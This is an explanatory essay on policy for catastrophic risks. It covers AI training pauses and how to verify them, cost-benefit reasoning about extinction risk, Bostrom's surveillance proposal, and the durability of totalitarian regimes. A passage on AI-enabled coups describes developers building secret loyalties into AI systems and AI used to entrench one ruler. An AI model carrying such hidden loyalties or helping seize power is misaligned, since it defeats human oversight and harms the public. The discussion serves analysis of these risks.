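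On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a longer delay. The company would wait at least six weeks, until January, before starting the main training run of its next model, and would use the time to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) and estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days.

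A single company's delay achieves little, partly because its other work continues. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research, so the postponed run may start with better methods and make up some of the lost time. The danger also arrives as soon as any developer builds the technology. If a company is three days ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay postpones the danger by only three days, and if it is behind, the delay doesn't postpone the danger at all. A delay could achieve more if rivals followed the company's example and slowed down, but they might also see a chance to overtake it.

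A joint delay would have to include every developer close to the frontier. Developers of freely downloadable models are only months behind the leading American companies, so even if all of those companies stopped, others could catch up within a few months, or perhaps somewhat later if they depend on copying the leaders. The agreement would also have to cover research that makes training more efficient, or companies would resume with much of the progress already made.

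If AI companies agreed to pause training, each would need evidence that the others had stopped. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot distinguish a banned training run from running existing models for customers, so inspectors would need access to computing records or the chips themselves. Companies might also need government permission, since competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. They would also have to agree on what safety work to finish before resuming.

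*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that an extra year before superintelligent AI could reduce total risk even if other dangerous technologies kept advancing. It does not recommend waiting centuries, because the dangers from those other technologies would accumulate.

### When restraint works

Restraint has worked best when few people could make a technology, it brought little profit, its harm was clear and violations were easy to detect. Few cases meet all four conditions:

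| Technology | Makers | Demand or profit | Harm | Detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Few states | High for some states | Clear | Fairly easy | Nine states have them |
| Human cloning | Specialised laboratories | Very low | Widely accepted | Hard in a private clinic | Bans have largely held |
| Germline editing | Many skilled laboratories | Low but rising | Clear for now, because the method is unsafe | Hard | One known violator |
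| Strong encryption in the 1990s | Anyone with a computer | High | Disputed | Very hard | US export controls failed |
| Mirror life | No one yet | Low | Clear to most experts who have studied it | Hard | Scientists hold back; few formal rules |
| Frontier AI | A few companies | Very high | Disputed | Data centres easy, their use hard | Short pauses by single companies |

Low demand seems to matter most in whether a society can refuse a technology, since bans on cloning have held even though a secret attempt would be hard to detect. The record is therefore less encouraging than it looks, because some of the successes required people to give up something hardly anyone wanted. Those cases are weak evidence about whether people could give up AI.

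Societies sometimes refuse profitable technologies. The European Union has kept most genetically modified crops out of its fields, though farmers elsewhere grow them on a huge scale. A European who dislikes these crops still benefits from the refusal at home. But refusing a technology that could endanger everyone protects nobody if another country goes ahead with it.

Governments can change some of these conditions. In 2006 the United States wanted to limit online gambling but could not watch every gambler, so it barred banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. Some people got around the rule, but Sandberg credits it with preventing a large online market aimed at Americans. For AI, the closest equivalent to payment processing is the supply of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make.

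## How much to spend against an unlikely disaster

Most countries lost almost nothing by giving up human cloning, but protection against pandemics or nuclear war is expensive, and the disaster may never come even without it. Governments therefore need a rule for deciding how much to spend, and the rules that economists, philosophers and lawyers have proposed can lead to very different decisions about the same programme.

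Suppose a country of 340 million people, about the population of the United States, can spend $400 billion over ten years on vaccines, disease monitoring, arms control and AI safety research. Suppose this would cut each citizen's chance of dying in a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points.

### Ordinary cost-benefit analysis

With that cut in risk, the programme would save 340,000 lives on average. It would most likely make no difference, because the catastrophe probably wouldn't happen even without it, but it has a small chance of saving most of the population.

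Government agencies use the "value of a statistical life" to compare lives with money. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,200 to cut their own risk of death by one in 10,000, together they would pay $12 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. At $12 million each, 340,000 lives are worth about $4 trillion, ten times the programme's cost.

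Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, applied this argument to an actual list of measures, using more cautious numbers. They counted only catastrophes that kill at least 5 billion people, and assumed that the measures would reduce the chance of such a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Since it would kill at least five people in nine, this would save about 181,500 Americans on average. They valued each life at only $7 million and discounted the total by 7 percent a year for ten years. The benefit still came to $646 billion, against a cost of less than $400 billion. About 80 percent of the benefit would go to Americans already alive, so the measures would be worth funding even to people who cared nothing about foreigners or later generations.

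The result depends almost entirely on the assumed 0.1. If the programme cut each citizen's risk by one in a million, it would save 340 expected lives, worth about $4 billion, or 1 percent of the programme's cost. To break even, it would have to cut the risk by about one in 10,000. Nobody can measure whether the true reduction is larger or smaller than that. Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that all fit the available evidence, and find it plausible that the measures would prevent a global catastrophe in at least one world in 1,000. Their best guess is one in 200.

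Whether that is plausible depends on how large the danger is. Relying mainly on Ord's estimates, Shulman and Thornley put the chance of a global catastrophe from AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war at about 1.85 percent per decade. The measures would then have to remove only about a twentieth of the danger. If the true chance were a tenth as large, they would have to remove more than half of it, which is much less plausible.

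The case for preventing pandemics is firmer because it doesn't depend on an unprecedented event. Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion by one estimate, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, more than Shulman and Thornley expect their pandemic measures to cost. The size of that cut is still a guess.

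Even on generous assumptions, the rule doesn't justify unlimited spending. Suppose the existential risk from engineered pathogens is 1 percent, safer research would halve the chance of an outbreak, and early detection would halve the chance that an outbreak ends in catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other would remove only another quarter of a point, because each new measure has less remaining risk to reduce.

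### Counting people who have not been born

The estimated benefit of preventing extinction is far larger if it includes future generations. In 2013 Bostrom pointed out that if a billion people at a time lived on Earth for another billion years, there would be at least 10<sup>16</sup> future lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10 billion expected lives. At $12 million each, those lives would be worth about a thousand times everything the world produces in a year.

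Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots". A government that accepted it would pay scientists to leave any field with a slight risk, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund them, and voters would soon remove it. Shulman and Thornley would let citizens decide what the distant future is worth to them. If Americans were willing to contribute an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year, which they think could build extensive refuges where survivors could wait out a disaster and then rebuild.

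The philosopher David Thorstad objects to the arithmetic itself. Bostrom's 10<sup>16</sup> lives require humanity to last a billion years after it escapes the present danger. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out what happens if the danger continues. His simplest model, which he takes from Ord, treats every existential catastrophe as extinction. Each century that humanity survives is worth *v*, and the risk of extinction in each century is *r*. The chance of surviving the next two centuries is (1 − *r*)<sup>2</sup>, the chance of surviving three is (1 − *r*)<sup>3</sup>, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

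V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)<sup>2</sup> + v(1 − r)<sup>3</sup> + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk is 20 percent per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries.

Now suppose a programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and does nothing about later risks. The chance of surviving the century rises by *fr*. Survivors get the value of this century, *v*, and then face the same prospects as before, worth v(1 − r)/r. Those two amounts add up to v/r. The gain is the extra chance of survival multiplied by what survival is worth:

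gain = fr × v/r = fv

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion does not depend on how high the risk is. A higher risk makes the programme more likely to save humanity, but it also means that humanity dies of something else sooner. Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether it falls from 20 percent to 10 or from 2 percent to 1, and removing this century's risk altogether is worth one century.

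This makes Bostrom's number much smaller. Suppose the risk is one in six in every century, as Ord estimates for this one, and about 10 billion people live in each century. Surviving this century is then worth six centuries, or 60 billion lives, so a one-in-a-million cut in risk saves 60,000 expected lives instead of 10 billion. About 8,000 of the 60,000 are people alive today. Counting future generations therefore makes the cut several times more valuable, whereas with Bostrom's number it would be about a million times more valuable.

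Thorstad shows that some obvious changes to the model don't make reducing risk much more valuable when the risk is high. With a 20 percent risk per century, if the value of each century grows with the square of the number of centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times the value of our century. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of the value of our century.

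A vast gain requires the danger to be temporary, like Ord's Precipice. Carl Sagan had earlier called such a period a "time of perils". Thorstad calculated the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if it is 20 percent per century during the perils and much lower afterwards. The results are in centuries of human life at its present value:

| Later risk per century | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
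|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The perilous period has to be short because humanity must survive all of it to reach the safe period. At a 20 percent risk per century, the chance of surviving fifty centuries is about one in 70,000, so making the first century safer hardly helps. The risk after the perilous period has to be low because it determines how long the safe period lasts.

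Thorstad doubts that either condition holds. For example, if greater unity led a country with a twentieth of the world's people to care about everyone, prevention would become only twenty times as important to it. He takes more seriously the idea that rich societies buy safety, which he discusses using an earlier version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. His main objection was that consumption caused the risk in that version, whereas the most feared dangers come from new technology. The later version ties risk to technology, so his objection is now somewhat weaker.

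Uncertainty about the future also weakens Thorstad's argument. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to think humanity either very likely or very unlikely to survive for a billion years. Suppose there is only a 1 percent chance that the perils will end after two centuries and leave a risk of one in a million per century. That chance alone makes cutting this century's risk by a tenth worth about 160 centuries. Thorstad has shown that the case for an astronomical gain depends on the danger being temporary, but anyone who rejects that case has to be almost certain that the danger is permanent.

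### When the losses have no limit

Thorstad and Bostrom disagree about a finite number, but the economist Martin Weitzman argued that for some dangers, including climate change, the expected loss might not be finite. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), he derived this result, which he called the "dismal theorem", from the difficulty of learning about extreme events.

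Suppose scientists expect 3 °C of warming and think the possible errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 1 °C. The chance of more than 10 °C is then about one in 800 billion. But if there is a one-in-ten chance that the standard deviation is really 3 °C, the chance of more than 10 °C rises to about one in 1,000, which is hundreds of millions of times higher. Extreme events are rare, so no finite set of data can entirely remove doubt about the spread. This doubt gives the distribution a thick tail, meaning that the probability falls only slowly as outcomes get worse.

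The harm rises quickly as consumption falls, because losing half of a small income hurts more than losing half of a large one. On a common assumption, each halving of consumption does twice as much harm as the one before. If each further halving were two-thirds less likely than the last, the probabilities would shrink faster than the harm grew, and the total expected loss would be finite. In a thick tail, the probability might fall much more slowly, for example in proportion to 1/*n*<sup>5</sup> for *n* halvings. Ten halvings would then add less to the expected loss than one does, but thirty would add over twenty times as much as one, and forty over five thousand times as much, so the total would grow without limit.

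Thirty halvings would leave people with a billionth of their income, which is far too little to live on. Weitzman therefore capped the loss, using something like the value of a statistical life for civilisation as a whole, but the amount worth spending then depends on the cap. He calculated that with a cap of 1,000 times a person's consumption, society should give up about 83 percent of its consumption to avoid a 0.5 percent chance of a life-ending catastrophe. With a cap of 100 times, roughly the value that people's ordinary choices about risk imply, the same formula gives about 33 percent.

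Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the unlimited version leads to absurd decisions. If zero consumption were infinitely bad, the world would have to spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10<sup>1,000,000</sup>. He also pointed out that the theorem doesn't include policies. If nothing could stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect spending, however terrible they would be.

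Nordhaus then looked for thick tails in economic history. Across 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, output per person fell by more than half in about 1 percent of the cases he counted. Larger falls were rare enough that the expected loss would stay finite unless people disliked losses about twice as strongly as economists usually assume. These findings are reassuring about wars and depressions in single countries, but they are weak evidence about a worldwide collapse, because a ruined country could still trade with its neighbours and receive aid.

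Later climate evidence also weakens Weitzman's case. He assumed a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually warm the planet by more than 10 °C, including the effect of gases released by thawing soils. In 2021 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would very likely cause between 2 and 5 °C of warming, though its measure leaves out some of the slower releases from soils.

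Weitzman admitted that he didn't know how much caution his theorem called for, and he worried that following it literally could stop all progress. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. His most useful advice still holds despite Nordhaus's criticism. Before leaving out the worst outcomes because their probabilities are small and vague, an analyst should check whether including them would change the decision.

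### Preparing for the worst case

Weitzman's method still needs probabilities. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, argues that people can sometimes list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely they are. He borrows an example from the philosopher Jon Elster, who noted that a political scientist could give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the number.

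In such cases some people favour the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between an option that brings either $100 or a bullet and one that brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without any idea of the odds, most people would take the second. John Rawls thought the rule made sense when three conditions all hold: people can't assign reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum the rule guarantees, and the other options have outcomes they could hardly accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic.

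Strict maximin favours spending nothing on the $400 billion programme, because the programme makes a catastrophe less likely but doesn't rule it out. The worst outcome is the catastrophe whether or not the country pays, and it is worse if the money has also been spent. The rule supports precaution only when a measure can eliminate the worst case, as a worldwide halt to research on mirror bacteria might.

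Jonas's rule of giving fear priority and the precautionary principle are both related to maximin. In its strong forms, the precautionary principle requires regulators to avoid any step that might cause serious harm until someone shows that it is safe. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defended a narrower version that covers only possible catastrophes. He gave three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and uncertainty differs from measurable risk.

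Sunstein is also a leading critic of the general principle. In *Paralyzing Principle* he objects that risks lie on every side, so complete precaution would mean "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all." Jonas's rule has the same problem when both forecasts are bad. The programme's vaccine laboratories could leak a virus, for example, but without new vaccines a natural virus could kill millions. Limiting the principle to catastrophes doesn't remove this conflict. Sunstein adds that eliminating a worst case can mean losing a possible "miracle", such as cures that an advanced AI might have found.

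Total ignorance is rare. Experts who can't agree on a probability can often agree on a range, which may be enough to decide. The $400 billion programme breaks even if it cuts each citizen's risk by about one in 10,000. If every adviser puts the cut somewhere between one in 5,000 and one in 100, the government can go ahead without agreeing on a figure. If the range runs from one in a million to one in 100, this method fails because the break-even point lies inside the range. The legal scholar Daniel Farber warns that an analysis can go badly wrong if it then ignores the catastrophe because nobody can put a number on it. He recommends comparing detailed scenarios as one way to proceed.

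### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

Expected value has a stranger problem, which philosophers call fanaticism. Suppose a scheme has one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of creating the 10<sup>38</sup> simulated lives that Bostrom once estimated could be lived in a single century. It would create 100 million expected lives, about 300 times as many as the $400 billion programme would save. A government that simply maximised expected lives would cancel the vaccines and fund the scheme. It would then drop that scheme for the next one that promised even more, and might spend all its money with almost no chance of achieving anything.

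Large risks often consist of many small ones, so a rule of ignoring chances below some threshold, such as one in a million, can miss a large risk. Suppose a dam has 1,000 bolts, and each has an independent one-in-two-million chance of failing and flooding the town below. An inspector who applied the threshold to each bolt would ignore them all, even though the chance that the town floods is about one in 2,000.

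Another solution is to put an upper limit on how much any outcome can be worth, but this also has a drawback. Suppose a government can either save a million lives for certain or take a 99 percent chance of saving ten million. Most people would choose the gamble. Now let the government repeat the swap, each time multiplying the number of lives by ten and the probability by 0.99. Every swap looks as good as the first, but after 2,000 of them the chance of saving anyone is about one in 500 million. With an upper limit on value, the government would stop at some point before then, but there it would have to turn down a chance to save ten times as many lives because the probability was slightly lower. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have used sequences like this to show that every theory has at least one unattractive implication: the reckless final gamble, an excessively timid refusal, or preferences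 that don't form a consistent order.

There is no generally accepted way to weigh a minute probability of an enormous loss, but governments can make most of their decisions without one. A one-in-1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe is not tiny, and Shulman and Thornley's case for spending counts only people who could die in the next ten years. The problem becomes serious when the case for spending depends on both a minute probability and an enormous future population, because there is little evidence for either number.

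### Why governments spend less than the ordinary rule supports

By Shulman and Thornley's figures, the United States spends far less than even ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support. They report that it spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019 and that funding to prevent future pandemics had not grown much since. Much of the spending was also poorly suited to the most extreme biological threats.

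Protection against a global catastrophe is a global public good, since it reaches every country whether or not that country paid. A country of 5 million people that bought the whole $400 billion programme would save 5,000 of its own citizens on average, a benefit of $60 billion, so it would do better to wait for someone else to pay. This explains why small countries do little, but not why the United States does little, since its own benefit would be about $4 trillion even if no other country contributed. Sharing the cost matters more for expensive measures. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a $1 trillion programme that cut the risk by the same 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone but worthwhile for a group of countries.

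Elections provide a better explanation. If the chance of a global catastrophe is 1.85 percent per decade, it is about 0.75 percent in a four-year term. A president who cancelled the programme would have a better than 99 percent chance of leaving office before any such catastrophe, and could spend the $400 billion on things voters would notice. A president who kept it would get little credit, since nobody can point to the disaster it prevented. Citizens face a similar problem. Nearly everyone would benefit from a safer world, but a person who spends years campaigning for one does much of the work and gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

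The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener adds a psychological explanation in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), arguing that people misjudge and mismanage catastrophes so rare that they have never seen one. In the familiar "tragedy of the commons", by contrast, people overuse a shared resource such as a fishery because each keeps their whole catch but bears only part of the damage. Societies can learn to stop, since they see the fish disappear. The public often worries more than experts do about dangers it has experienced, but Wiener argues that experts worry more than the public about these rare catastrophes. He thinks the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for early precaution than uncertainty is, though he also warns that a careless precaution can create a new catastrophic risk.

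A survey that Shulman and Thornley cite fits this explanation. Only 23 percent of people judged human extinction to be uniquely bad compared with a disaster that killed nearly everyone. When the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, the figure rose to 50 percent. Many people evidently don't think about the distant future until someone mentions it.

Covid-19 shows that difficulty imagining a disaster doesn't fully explain the failure to spend money on preventing one. By 2021 every voter and politician had lived through a severe pandemic, so they no longer had to imagine one. Yet when Congress turned President Biden's Build Back Better bill into the Inflation Reduction Act in 2022, it dropped the bill's $2.7 billion for preventing pandemics, less than a thousandth of what Covid-19 had cost the country.

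## Whether stronger central authority would lower the total risk

A world government could make every country pay for protection against pandemics and order every state to give up its most dangerous weapons. But if it turned oppressive, the result could itself be a catastrophe, because its subjects would have nowhere to flee and no outside power could defeat it. Bostrom takes this danger seriously but thinks some technologies might make a world government the only way to survive.

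### A camera around every neck

If anyone could destroy a city with household materials, police would have to catch attackers while they were still preparing. Bostrom imagines a state that does this with a "freedom tag", a device everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send encrypted video and sound to AI programs, which track the wearer's hands and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can send a drone, call the police or ask the wearer to explain. Software blurs intimate parts of the body, and AI and human supervisors check the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian name as a reminder of the other ways a state could use the device.

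He calculates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost less than 1 percent of world GDP if the system cost about $140 per person a year. For today's population of about 8.2 billion, that would be about $1.15 trillion a year. He thinks the system might even save money by nearly eliminating many ordinary crimes.

Errors could be a bigger obstacle than cost. Suppose 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people are plotting mass murder, and the system catches all of them but also wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000. It would flag 800,000 innocent people, a hundred for every plotter. Bostrom expects the public to support locking up innocent people in that proportion once attackers have ruined a few major cities, but few voters would support it before any attack.

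He suggests that a state could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, since a dangerous discovery might leave too little time to build it. He admits this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", which a later ruler could switch on. As a safeguard, several independent bodies might have to agree before anyone could use the system, and each official might see only the information needed for a given decision. He also argues that a careful project in calm times could pre-empt a cruder one that frightened governments would rush through after an attack.

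Bostrom also worries that surveillance could help despots crush rebellions, and that people may stop voicing unpopular opinions if they know everything they say is on record. He sees a world government as a single point of failure, because a group that captured it could forbid the experiments that might show people a better way to live. Surveillance by separate states would avoid that problem but might make interstate wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on modern governments' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their citizens.

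Strategic Foresight Group's *Future Shock* argues that states are probably a larger threat to humanity than small groups, because they have more power and coordinate better. If so, Bostrom's tags would give more power to the more dangerous party. Cremer and Kemp add that there is little or no evidence that mass surveillance has prevented terrorist attacks in the United States. This is a good reason to doubt existing programmes, but it is weaker evidence against Bostrom's, because collecting telephone records is very different from watching what everyone does with their hands.

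### Why tyrannies have ended

Every totalitarian regime so far has either fallen or lasted less than a century, so none has yet become a lock-in. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a study by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, attributes this to outside rivals, resistance at home and the problem of succession. Foreign armies defeated Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and after Mao's death Deng Xiaoping let people in China return to fairly normal lives.

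In an extract from his chapter on totalitarianism (Econlib, 2005), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that a regime needs reliable successors to last. To keep up with freer rivals, it has to let its future leaders learn about the outside world, but what they learn may destroy their faith in the system. If it isolates them, it falls behind. A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma because it would have no rivals. North Korea is a partial exception, since the Kim family has passed power from father to son twice despite having a much freer and richer country across the border.

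AI could weaken all of these limits. A state with much better AI than its rivals might conquer or intimidate them. Programs that read everyone's messages could find a resistance movement while it had only a few members. A dictator could instruct an AI system to preserve the regime after his death, and error-correcting software could keep the system's goals from drifting.

AI could also make it easier to seize power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, points out that people trying to take over a country have always needed many others to help them. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, some soldiers were slow to carry out their orders, and lawmakers voted to end it within hours. An army of machines loyal to one leader would obey without delay. The paper also warns that developers could build secret loyalties into AI systems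 that an army later adopts, and that a few people could have sole access to the systems most useful for planning a coup. A government that confined advanced AI to one secure project for safety reasons would make such exclusive access more likely.

Keeping power forever is much harder than taking it. If a regime had a 2 percent chance of falling each year, it would last fifty years on average, and its chance of lasting a thousand would be about one in 600 million. To have an even chance of lasting that long, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07 percent. In the Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point in his own argument that this could be the most important century in history. In an online discussion, *Could a 'permanent global totalitarian state' ever be permanent?*, one participant doubts that any oppressive system could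 last a hundred generations, because the accidents of heredity upset rulers' plans. Another replies that a regime could use genetic engineering to make its subjects docile.

A tyranny run by AI would also need a system that did what the dictator wanted for centuries without supervision. If nobody learns to build one, a dictator who hands power to a machine will probably lose control of it too.

According to Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least a thousand. That is about 0.5 percent per century if the risk is constant. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 percent, using what it calls a highly simplified calculation. In his chapter, Caplan raised his figure to 25 percent if the number of countries fell to one, and lowered it to 0.1 percent if the number did not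 fall. Caplan's estimates are one person's guesses, but they show that he fears unification far more than any existing dictatorship.

### Weighing one disaster against another

Suppose strong worldwide control would cut the chance of devastation this century from 10 percent to 4 percent but add a 5 percent chance of lasting tyranny. If the two outcomes are equally bad, control lowers the total risk by one percentage point. If tyranny is twice as bad, its 5 points count as 10, and control raises the total by four. Control lowers the total only if tyranny is less than 1.2 times as bad as devastation.

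The answer is just as sensitive to the other numbers:

| Assumption | Net gain if tyranny is equally bad | Net gain if tyranny is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1 | −4 |
| Control cuts devastation only to 7% | −2 | −7 |
| Control adds only 2% to the chance of tyranny | 4 | 2 |
| Control cuts devastation from 30% to 12% | 13 | 8 |

Bostrom's argument about acting in calm times supports the third row. If frightened governments would probably impose harsh surveillance after an attack anyway, a careful system built beforehand would add less to the risk of tyranny. Caplan doubted that the original danger was large. In 2008 he wrote that nuclear war was the only catastrophe on a long list that gave him pause, so he saw little for a world government to prevent. Someone who agrees with him about tyranny but takes AI or engineered pandemics more seriously could reach the opposite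 conclusion.

How much worse tyranny is than devastation depends partly on whose future counts. Humanity could recover from devastation as Bostrom defines it but not from a truly permanent tyranny, so a person who cares mainly about the distant future should probably count the tyranny as far more than twice as bad. A parent who mainly wants her children to live might prefer tyranny to devastation.

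Only some of the factors that affect the total risk can be measured. Engineers could measure a surveillance system's cost and error rate in a trial, and historians can count how often free countries have become dictatorships. About half the world's countries are autocracies according to V-Dem, a research institute that 80,000 Hours cites, so we can't assume that a world government would stay free. But nobody can measure the danger from weapons that don't exist yet, or how long a tyranny equipped with AI would last. How much worse one of these outcomes would be than the other is a moral judgement, which surveys of people's opinions couldn't settle.

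Having many countries limits the harm when one turns totalitarian. Suppose any government has a 0.5 percent chance of turning totalitarian each year. A world of 190 countries would produce about one new totalitarian regime a year, but the other countries could shelter refugees and resist it. At the same rate, a single world government would have a 39 percent chance of turning totalitarian within a century. The worked example's 5 percent chance of *lasting* tyranny would then be right only if about seven in eight such regimes eventually fell without outside help.

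Under a world federation, a would-be despot could still cite enemies at home to justify seizing extra powers, and if the government existed to prevent extinction, he could always cite a threat of extinction. This weakens an objection from a reader who commented on the 2005 Econlib post, that a federation with a good constitution would deprive a despot of his usual excuse, a foreign enemy.

### Between anarchy and a world state

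Deudney prefers a system of mutual restraints, which he calls "negarchy", to a world state. His main historical example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states kept their own militias and the federal government had only a small army, so neither could easily dominate the other. The arrangement lasted more than seventy years, but it broke down over slavery, and the war killed at least 600,000 people. A similar breakdown among nuclear-armed states could be far worse.

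The risk from a central authority depends heavily on how many of its member bodies must agree before it can act. Suppose five independent bodies jointly control a surveillance system, and each has a 10 percent chance of falling under a despot's control over a century. If all five must agree before anyone can use the system, the chance that despots control it is one in 100,000. But if each body also has a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing in an emergency, the chance that at least one blocks a necessary step is 41 percent. If any three can act together, both risks fall below 1 percent. These figures hold only if the bodies fail independently, and an ideology that spread across borders could take hold in several at once.

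The United Nations Security Council is closer to the version that requires all five to agree, because any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, asks who could speak for humanity if astronomers found signs of alien technology. He blames the UN's weakness in global crises mainly on its members' failure to agree, and thinks the world will probably need a stronger and more democratic UN. Strengthening the UN without changing its voting rules would leave the veto in place.

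Uchaev (2021), in *The Anthropocene Consensus*, would keep sovereign states but limit their freedom by making them responsible for everyone's survival. Other countries would then have a legitimate interest in a state's internal affairs, though he wants them to rely on dialogue and strictly limit the use of force. He suggests starting with a duty to control possible sources of epidemics. This proposal is practical, but he bases it on the riskier claim that human survival is an absolute value that overrides all others. He argues that this claim could not justify mass sacrifice the way utopias have, because it promises no ideal future. But governments often claim emergency powers by promising only to prevent a disaster.

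Regional bodies are another way to share power. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, which had both run secret nuclear programmes, created a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Members of the European Union make many laws together but keep their own armies, and Britain was able to leave. If one regional body became oppressive, people elsewhere would still be free to criticise it and offer a better example. However, regional bodies would not cover every country, and a pathogen from one outside them could still spread worldwide.

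These arrangements suit dangers that come from a few governments, because inspectors can visit those governments' weapons and factories. They would do much less against a lone attacker with an easily made weapon. Every state would still have to police its own people, which is the problem Bostrom describes.

### Citizens' assemblies

Cremer and Kemp favour citizens' assemblies. Organisers usually choose the members by lottery, and the members hear from experts, discuss the evidence and vote. Cremer and Kemp think ordinary citizens would be extremely unlikely to agree to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a distant utopia.

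They also argue that assemblies would make better judgements. They cite Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of individually better ones who all think alike. In that model, though, everyone can recognise a better answer when someone proposes it. That condition holds for repairing an engine, because people can see whether it starts, but it often fails for a catastrophe that has never happened.

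Citizens' assemblies on climate policy show that ordinary people will recommend costly measures. In 2017, 80 percent of the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly said they would pay higher taxes on activities that emit a lot of carbon. Ireland later passed a law raising its carbon tax every year, although the Green Party's entry into government may explain this equally well. The 150 members of France's climate convention produced 149 proposals in about nine months. President Macron had promised to pass their work on "without filter", but he rejected some proposals and his government weakened others. The members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10 on average.

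Assemblies may also attract unusual people. In 2019, the organisers of Climate Assembly UK wrote to 30,000 households, and only 1,748 people, about 6 percent, agreed to take part. The organisers chose 110 of them to match the population's age, education and level of concern about climate change, but could not correct for every difference between volunteers and other people.

The evidence on AI is thinner. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. About half of the ideas overlapped with the company's own principles. A model trained on the public's version did about as well on tests of ability as one trained on the company's, and showed less social bias. But participants voted online, without meeting, on a chatbot's manners and values, so the exercise is weak evidence of whether citizens could decide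 when to halt a dangerous training run.

An assembly that needs nine months to reach a decision can't respond to an outbreak that spreads in weeks, but it could decide beforehand which emergency powers a government may use and when they must end. Some subjects would remain difficult, because members could hardly judge the danger of an easily made weapon without learning something about how to make it.

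### Democracies and autocracies in an emergency

Uchaev sets out theoretical arguments that autocracies may adapt faster to sudden change and that democracies may learn more because people can report failures. China's response to Covid-19 offered evidence for both. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about the new disease. China then imposed severe lockdowns that kept deaths very low for almost three years. It ended them abruptly in December 2022, when many old people still lacked enough vaccine doses. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* that about 1.87 million more people than usual died in the next two months.

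Even that toll was about 1.3 deaths per 1,000 people, less than half the rate in the United States over the whole pandemic. But democracies also differed widely. New Zealand had fewer deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, while Peru had one of the highest death rates in the world. Being an island helped New Zealand, and Peru's hospitals were short of oxygen and intensive-care beds, so we can't learn much about elections from either result.

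Official death tolls are a poor basis for comparison because governments can hide deaths or fail to count them. The World Health Organization estimated that Russia had about 1.07 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, more than three times its official count of Covid-19 deaths. India, which has competitive elections, undercounted even more, with an estimated 4.7 million excess deaths against an official figure of about 480,000.

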